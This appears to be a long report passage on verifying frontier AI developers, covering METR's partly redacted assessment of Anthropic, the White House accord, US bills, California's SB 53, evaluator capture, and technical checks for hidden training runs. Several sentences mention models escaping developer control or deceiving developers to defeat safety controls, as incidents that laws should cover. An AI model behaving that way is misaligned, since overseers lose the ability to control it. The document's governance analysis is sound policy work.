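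*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

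The public sentence was literally accurate, so a regulator with only the public report would have had no grounds to question it. METR could see that the wording hid how close the estimate was. Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing doesn't show that METR's work caused the change.

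### Conclusions without the evidence

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

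METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim in making redactions was to stop rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. This is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one company might help others do the same. But it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead, and readers can't tell which motive lay behind a particular redaction.

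A reader can conclude that METR holds the views it published and was willing to contradict its host on a sensitive subject. That makes the assessment more credible than the company's own report. But the reader can't repeat the analysis or judge whether another expert would agree. This is a serious limitation because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to weigh it.

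Foreign governments would find such a report even harder to use. A Chinese official has little reason to accept an American non-profit's conclusion about an American company if the non-profit can't show its evidence. New START's inspectors didn't publish their evidence either, but each government relied on inspectors it had sent itself.

A second evaluator could reduce the problem by reading the same unredacted evidence and publishing whether it agrees with the first. Companies could also ask evaluators narrower questions. For example, METR could publish a yes-or-no answer to "Did Anthropic perform any training run above 10^26 FLOP that it did not declare?" without revealing the size or purpose of any run. This approach would work poorly for research acceleration because people disagree about how to measure it.

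### The White House accord

In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has four points, centred on internal controls and independent audits. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board would review how well the controls worked.

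President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a set of deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

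| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The companies agreed to these dates with the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The December list names SpaceX, which owns xAI. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

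A company could therefore hire an auditor on 30 December, give it a few documents to read, and meet the deadline. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The accord sets a deadline for hiring evaluators, though no one has yet agreed on what their job should be. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the computing power that AI developers use, are not among the six signatories.

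Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups called for compulsory audits in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition wrote that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord has that limit, but it commits Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX to admit some kind of auditor, a practice Congress can build on.

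### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
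| Who evaluates | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before a model's internal or external deployment | Before release | In the July version, continuously, with a public report due by release |
| Federal safety standards | Binding | Approval required for each advanced model | None that bind |
| How to stop a model | The commerce secretary blocks its release or issues an emergency order | The regulator withholds approval | In the July version, an attorney general asks a court to block it |

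The three proposals in the table would do little to provide advance notice of training. Hashim and colleagues describe checks on models that already exist, and mention neither a duty to announce a training run before it starts nor a right to inspect a data centre. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to checking training, because government evaluators working inside a company would probably hear about its large runs. Its sponsors could easily add a formal duty to notify the evaluators, since they would already be there.

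The SAFE AI Act, an American draft bill, also covers models that a company keeps for its own use. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission of such models. The American bill would require a test before the company's own staff could start using one. The test would come after training, so it could not prevent the model from being created.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep within limits on how fast abilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is the most obvious input. If CAISI set a limit of 10^27 FLOP per run, it would have to know the size of every large run and make sure that companies had not left any out. Evaluators in a company's offices could read its plans, but only cluster records would reveal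 a run that the plans omitted. The government would therefore need many of the procedures for declaring runs and accounting for compute to enforce the limit.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by then be about 11 times as large as they are now. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost at once. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), this power is for stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That standard suits a finished model better than a training run, which is unlikely to look immediately dangerous while under way.

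Schiff announced the MONITOR Act, which amounts to a licensing system, on 3 December. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and argued for making them compulsory. Needing a licence gives companies a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators, because delays cost them sales, but this does not apply to models they never plan to release. A licensing law would also make inspections easier to defend under the US Constitution, for the reasons given in the section on the US reporting rule.

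The FRONTIER Act has changed since Trahan introduced it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the original as pending in a House committee since 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that, under the original, developers had duties from the day they crossed a compute threshold. The largest also had to submit to outside verification. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) states that developers would publish a report on each new model before or when they deployed it. They would also have to tell the government about critical safety incidents, and large developers would report catastrophic risks from models in internal use.

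Some of those incidents need not involve any harm, such as a model escaping its developer's control or deceiving its developer to defeat safety controls. The July text defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the result is that the government can see a lot but act only on large events.

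The July version set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, a single violation would have to last almost two years for the penalty to equal the maximum EU fine for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

The July version let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their public reports. Private verifiers would still see these details, and a company would rely on contracts and the general law on trade-secret theft to stop verifiers from disclosing them. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would face a criminal law specific to federal employees, who can already go to prison for up to a year for disclosing trade secrets without authority.

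Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale specified in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The word "imminent" would exclude many risks, since a model that makes weapons easier to build might not cause harm until a year later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

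Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control. It would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What California already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is in force. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, as it does under the EU's AI Act.

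Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. All developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

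The most useful duty for verification requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. California can therefore learn about an unreleased model that would not appear in a public report. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP can start and finish between two summaries, and the developer doesn't have to announce it.

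The law doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow, justify them, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

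*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what rules would work. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California so far has to take much more on trust than it can verify, and Singer and colleagues concede that it needs stronger evaluation capacity and must make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

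Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares such state laws with a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Companies would prefer one set of rules, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. A federal law that overrode state laws without requiring inspections could leave officials with less information than California gets now.

### Who should do the evaluating, and at what cost

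Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. These sums are large for evaluators but small for companies that build clusters of 100,000 chips. The cost would be a much heavier burden for a young company with one large model, which is a good reason to limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers, as the July FRONTIER Act did.

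Skilled people may be harder to find than money. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticises OpenAI's proposals for a federal law because they depend on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits for which the methods do not yet exist.

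Supporters of private verifiers use the same shortage as an argument for licensing them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government can't just run the tests because nobody has developed them yet, and that competing private organisations might develop them sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that with only about five leading companies to assess, the government could work faster and more independently than a new market of assessors. Six evaluators per company would be only 30 people, so the government's problem would be pay and recruitment rather than numbers. The case for using the government is stronger still for checking training compute, because the arithmetic is well established and needs no new science of dangerous abilities.

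### Leaks and captured evaluators

Every evaluator with deep access is another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. An intelligence service that wanted Anthropic's methods might still find a small non-profit an easier target than Anthropic.

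Working on the company's premises and equipment reduces this danger, because the most sensitive files can stay on machines the company controls. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, plans and photographs likewise stay at the plant. Evaluators will still remember what they learn, and some will leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they have evaluated. Banning such moves for a year or two would help, but it would make recruiting evaluators harder.

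The deeper worry is that companies will capture their evaluators. Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A non-profit with large donations can meet that test more easily than Accenture, which earns money by helping clients deploy AI. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still be under pressure to please the company, because it could replace them the next year if it disliked their report.

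Financial auditing shows how conflicts of interest can go wrong. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts. The July FRONTIER Act would have made verifiers disclose their owners to the Commerce Department, though disclosing a conflict does not remove it. Congress's own auditors would also have reported each year on whether the new verification industry was still independent.

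It would be better if the regulator chose the evaluators and paid them from a common fund that the companies pay into. A company then couldn't withhold a contract from an evaluator. Evaluators could still become too friendly with the people they see every day, so they should also rotate between companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant for this reason.

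Government staff would not depend on the company's money, but they answer to politicians who may want an American company to win a race with China. Experts also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. Any inspectorate would be hard to staff without such people, which is a reason to have more than one evaluator look at the same evidence.

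### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can't recall the copies if they find a fault, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can fix or withdraw its model. Under a licensing system, a cautious regulator would therefore have reason to refuse approval to open-weight developers more often. But open-weight models let universities and small companies do research they could not otherwise afford, and American rules would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

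The reply is that a release especially needs checking beforehand if it can't be reversed. A high compute threshold would exempt most open-weight developers, including those who only fine-tune an existing model. The threshold would address the complaint about small developers, but only an agreement with other countries could resolve the one about foreign competition.

Notification, unlike licensing, would place little burden on open-weight developers. Many already publish their models' size and the amount of training data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can estimate the training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (6ND). Anyone who downloads a model can also count its parameters. Open-weight developers, who have the most to lose from licensing, are therefore among the easiest to check. If a company keeps its weights secret, outsiders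 can test its figures only if it gives them access.

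## Checking declared training runs inside a data centre

If a company says its cluster performed one declared training run and otherwise only inference, inspectors can't check this by counting the servers. They need evidence from the chips or attached equipment, and the company wants them to collect it without seeing its model.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check declared training runs inside a data centre, and later researchers still build on that proposal. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.

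### Snapshots and training records

The exact values of a model's weights at any moment depend on the data and settings the developer has used up to then. A copy of even a small part of the weights is therefore a trace of one particular run, and Shavit's procedure uses that trace.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the piece of the model in its memory. The company stores the copy. The chip keeps only a hash, a short code that can later confirm that a copy is genuine but doesn't reveal its contents.
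2. The developer keeps a training record for every run. It contains the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They compare serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. A company that doesn't want inspectors in its building can send the chips to a neutral site.
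4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching copy and record on a computing cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training. If they start at one checkpoint, use the recorded data and arrive very close to the next checkpoint, that stretch is probably genuine.
5. A program on the trusted cluster works out from the record how much compute the run used and whether it followed the rules.

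Step 3 includes a physical check because someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security features. Most ways of doing so damage the chip, and inspectors can look for that damage.

Shavit's design closes a gap in the proposed US reporting rule, which might have let a developer report one long run as several short ones. It would require every run to start from random weights made by a known generator, so nobody could present a partly trained model as an untrained one.

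Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training by having the chips store a hash of the plan. Such a hash would be useful in an advance notice of a training run. It reveals nothing when the developer files it, but inspectors can later use it to check that the developer carried out the run it announced. This works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data from those attempts doesn't exist before the run.

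Chip makers have built some of the security features that the design needs. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, NVIDIA fuses secret keys into the H100 at manufacture, and the chip can check that its firmware is approved and issue a signed report on its state. The survey cites a finding that these features did not yet protect a job spread over several chips, so they would not protect any large training run. It concludes that using the features to verify AI workloads still needs research and development.

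The security features used for these checks would also have to withstand a government's hackers. Baker and colleagues cite a count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable features from Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Shavit's snapshot firmware remains a proposal. It would have to identify which part of a chip's memory holds the weights and detect when the chip is doing unrelated work, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

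### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine 100,000 chips one by one. If a share f of the chips hold evidence of a violation and the inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips hold evidence and inspectors check 300 chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The chance is about the same whether the cluster has 10,000 chips or 100,000. If only 0.1% of the chips hold evidence, the inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

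The formula assumes that the inspectors draw from a complete list and that the operator can't predict the draw or swap chips afterwards. It also assumes that the evidence survives until the visit and that the inspectors recognise it. If only half of the chips used in a violation yield usable evidence, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the inspectors need about 600 checks instead of 300. Sampling can't find chips the operator never declared, because they aren't on the list.

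A violator can use fewer chips, but the hidden run then takes longer. A run limited to 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster has 1,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, these would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years to reach 10^26.

Shavit calculates how many checks particular runs would require. A run of about 10^25 FLOP that finishes in 30 days needs at least 3,800 H100s, even at full speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold one by the end of the run. If the owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need 771 checks a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run. They would need 24,300 checks a year to catch a run the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which is about a thirtieth as large.

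A snapshot from the early part of a run does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped training before reaching the limit. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the limit. An agency that wants to catch every run above 10^25 FLOP has to sample as if the limit were 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Shavit imagined a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks would grow with the stock of chips, because a run of a given size would occupy a smaller share of them.

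### Accounting for 90 days of computing

Sampling looks for traces of a forbidden run. Compute accounting asks whether the cluster had enough spare capacity to perform one. Over 90 days, or 7.8×10^6 seconds, the 100,000-chip cluster can perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3×10^26 FLOP

If inspectors can confirm logs for 80% of the data centre's computing capacity, about 6×10^25 FLOP remains unexplained, which is six times the EU threshold. To exclude a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for nearly 97% of the capacity. Excluding a run of 10^26 FLOP would require only 68%, so a higher threshold would be easier to enforce this way.

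Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because a fifth of one month's capacity is still 2×10^25 FLOP, and a developer can pause a hidden run and continue it the next month. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unexplained remainder over the longest time a run might take.

Uncertainty about utilisation also makes each declared job harder to check. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the operator claims 100 million, its engineers may have achieved only 28% utilisation, or someone may have used the other 31 million chip-hours for a second run, which could have reached 4.4×10^25 FLOP.

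Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this:

- Inspectors could assume that every declared job ran efficiently and leave the operator to explain the difference. The inspecting side could help honest but inefficient operators to improve.
- Inspectors could estimate the operations from the chips' power use. This is complicated because developers often have chips calculate the same intermediate result twice, to save memory, so a chip may perform more operations than 6ND predicts.
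- Inspectors could match the detailed power pattern of each chip-hour to a declared job.

Each method has a margin of error, and a developer that finds a more efficient way to train than inspectors assumed gains hidden capacity. Baker and colleagues think outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That tolerance shrinks as algorithms improve, so these measurements would work best in an agreement's early years.

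Some declared work isn't AI. An operator could move such jobs to ordinary processors, or inspectors could develop a separate way to check them. Inspectors can also use common sense. For example, Baker and colleagues remark that a major AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations could be suspicious.

### Counting and watching the chips

These calculations all start from the number of chips, which is the easiest thing to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year. A count exposes the site's size and location but nothing about the models.

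Inspectors have to make sure the count stays accurate after they leave. Scher and Thiergart borrow a method from the START nuclear treaty, in which both sides monitor everything that passes through a site's gates. They think a version for data centres would take less than two years to set up. Data centres already have security cameras, but inspectors would probably want to install their own and point them at the chips. The cameras would show whether anyone had removed, added or tampered with a chip. They would also record the layout and the staff's movements, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors view the recordings on site, as the IAEA does.

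Seals and tamper-evident cases protect the inspectors' equipment between visits. Inspectors have to check a random sample of them for signs of tampering. They could also visit while a data centre is under construction and compare the building with its plans, to check for hidden rooms that could hold another cluster.

These methods need little new technology, and a government could agree to them without risking its companies' models.

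### Logs, network traffic and reruns

A chip with trustworthy security features could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. It could also count its certificates so that the operator couldn't delete one unnoticed. Baker and colleagues consider this the most precise approach, because every other technical method infers the chips' activity from outside. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software. But the certificates can be trusted only if the chip is secure, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attack by a determined state.

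Network taps avoid relying on the chips. These devices copy data as it travels between servers, and analysts compare the copy with the declared job. The traffic on one server's connection can reach about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would keep only random samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal more, but would first require redesigning equipment that is often proprietary.

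Nobody yet has a complete method for proving from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a secure gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic so that both sides could verify it later. The captured traffic could include parts of the model and its training data, so a leak would be almost as serious as the theft of the model.

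Inspectors test whether a training record is true by rerunning randomly chosen stretches of the training, as in Shavit's design. They don't need to repeat the whole run, but even 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips 29 days. The results won't match exactly, because tiny differences in how the hardware performs the arithmetic add up, so inspectors have to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

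A training record might also reproduce the right checkpoints without being the model's true history. Researchers published a way to check training records in 2021, and others soon found ways to fool it. A later version adds tests that are hard for a forger to pass, such as checking that each checkpoint has memorised the data the developer claims to have used just before it. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited testing of these methods. A forgery confined to a few points in a long record could escape a random sample, so Baker and colleagues would also run tests that need little computation on every part of the record.

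Reruns therefore look promising as a way for a developer to prove its honesty, but are less certain to work against a state willing to spend heavily on a forgery. They also require access to the developer's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors may not need a full record of what every chip did. If a rule restricts only training, it is enough to show that the chips not used for declared training runs were answering users' requests.

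One way, proposed by Scher and Thiergart, is to make large training runs impractical by dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. At 40% utilisation, one group would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a large run would have to combine many groups. In the usual training method, the groups would exchange a correction for every weight at each step. These corrections would take up about 800 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, whereas a chatbot's answer takes up a few kilobytes.

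Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and the operator would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit on connection speed would inconvenience companies that generate images or video, which need faster connections. It might also have to be lowered over time, because researchers are learning to train models across distant sites with less communication. Still, it looks like one of the best options for an agreement that had to start soon.

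Inspectors could instead try to recognise training by its physical effects. Each training step includes work that inference doesn't need, such as updating the weights, and this changes a chip's power use. Scher and Thiergart doubted that such measurements would catch a state willing to accept slower training to disguise it. Four studies from 2026 have tested the idea.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a detector for hidden training that uses readings NVIDIA's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. In each of five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then improved the detector. The operator's own software collects these readings, so the method works against a dishonest operator only if something prevents the operator from falsifying them.

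Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping an external sensor around a chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but gave the detector no examples of AI training. The detector learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged anything else, much as Scher and Thiergart had suggested.

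Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, measured power at the supply for the whole building. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their detector follows that rhythm even as its speed changes.

| Study | Material | Main result | Hardest disguise |
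|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips at once | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200, including 680 of disguised training | 97% of undisguised work classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings of one H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected, usually within seconds |
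| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

These are good results for such a young field, and they make Scher and Thiergart's doubts look somewhat too pessimistic. But none of the four studies measured a real cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, less than one two-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The test also didn't include an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

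False alarms would be a serious problem at full scale. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted runs. On a cluster of 100,000 chips doing only permitted work, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms in each round of checks. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of the same size with one monitor per chip would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Since a large run needs thousands of chips, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips that behave suspiciously together, but nobody has tested how well this would work.

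Kimpson also found that the monitor depends on the first recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out something the company is allowed to do, the monitor raises constant alarms and they will notice the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor with a job they know is training, though this won't expose every kind of corruption.

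The building's meter has a different weakness because it detects a rhythm in power use, not training itself. Other equipment can produce a similar rhythm, and an operator with enough energy storage could smooth it out. Inspectors would therefore need to know what equipment is connected between the chips and the meter.

Disguising a training run slows it down or requires more compute, which helps inspectors more than the detection rates alone suggest. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests, Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective way to hide training from the building's meter required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. A run that normally takes 10^25 FLOP would need at least 1.9×10^25 FLOP if hidden this way.

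Compute accounting can use the fact that disguising a run takes extra compute. If confirmed logs cover 95% of the cluster's capacity over 90 days, about 1.6×10^25 FLOP is unaccounted for. An undisguised run of 10^25 FLOP would fit within that amount, but the disguised one would not. If the logs cover only 80%, either would fit. Inspectors who combine a power meter with fairly complete logs could therefore catch runs that they would miss with only one of the two.

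Sensors can also be used to spy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to reconstruct a model's design, its weights and even users' text. Their sensor took 10 million readings a second, whereas Kimpson and colleagues' method works in simulation with two a second. A host therefore has good reason to insist on the slowest sensor that can verify the training run.

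### Answers without secrets

The evidence needed to check a training run is also secret, so a check has to use it without revealing it to anyone. Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to do this, and Baker and colleagues describe how two governments that distrust each other might run one.

The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so that it could trust the results. The host would control the space around them, block radio signals, supervise the operators and make sure that nobody left with a storage device. The company would bring in its records, the computers would run the agreed tests, and only the agreed answers would leave the building.

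An inspector might ask, "Did this run use less than 10^26 FLOP?" A yes or no answer gives one bit of information. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up more than six trillion bits, so nobody could steal such a model through a few hundred of these answers. A rival could still learn something valuable from a well-chosen question about how a company trains its models, so the two sides would have to agree on which questions inspectors may ask as well as how many.

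The inspectors and the company would also disagree about who may see the tests. The company would want to read them in advance to be sure that they don't extract any other information, but a dishonest company could then prepare a record that passes. Shavit proposes making the company commit to its record with a hash before it knows how the inspectors will test it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the tests and keeping others secret.

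If a check returns only a "no", inspectors can't tell a violation from a faulty file without looking further. Human auditors could investigate, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues cite an idea from Ben Harack and colleagues to physically isolate volunteer auditors while they do this work. AI auditors could do the same job and have their memories wiped afterwards, if both governments trusted them.

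The protected-computing features in newer chips could perform similar checks without a special building. The UK's AI Security Institute has already piloted these features in confidential AI safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that the approach works between partners who want it to succeed. Two rival governments would first have to agree on whose chips to trust, and Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

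Interviews with staff need no special chips and could start almost immediately. There could be many people to interview, since Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees visit an office that the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. There, an employee could use a computer whose screen neither side's guards can see to read the parts of the company's declaration about their own work, and then tell the inspectors whether those parts are true.

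Interviews would catch a false declaration that many people know about. A government could limit a secret run to a small, loyal team, and that becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work of building models. By the time an agreement lets inspectors hold these interviews, there may be far fewer people to ask.

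## Draft AI treaties: undeclared sites, challenge inspections and penalties

Logs, power sensors and reruns can expose a false declaration only at data centres that inspectors already know about, so a treaty also has to deal with undeclared ones. The fullest draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. It has fifteen articles and a commentary.

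The draft treaty's writers want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They fear that building it with methods like today's would lead to human extinction, but they concede that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt. Governments that want a milder treaty could still use the draft's tools. A register of chips or a right to enter suspect sites would work in much the same way under a treaty that only required notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

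### Permission instead of notice

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Developers may perform runs below 10^22 FLOP without reporting them. Before a run between these limits starts, the state must report it to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

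The draft sets no notice period and doesn't need one, because no run can start without approval. Notice alone would achieve little at thresholds this low, because the 100,000-chip cluster from earlier sections passes 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes and 10^24 FLOP in seven hours.

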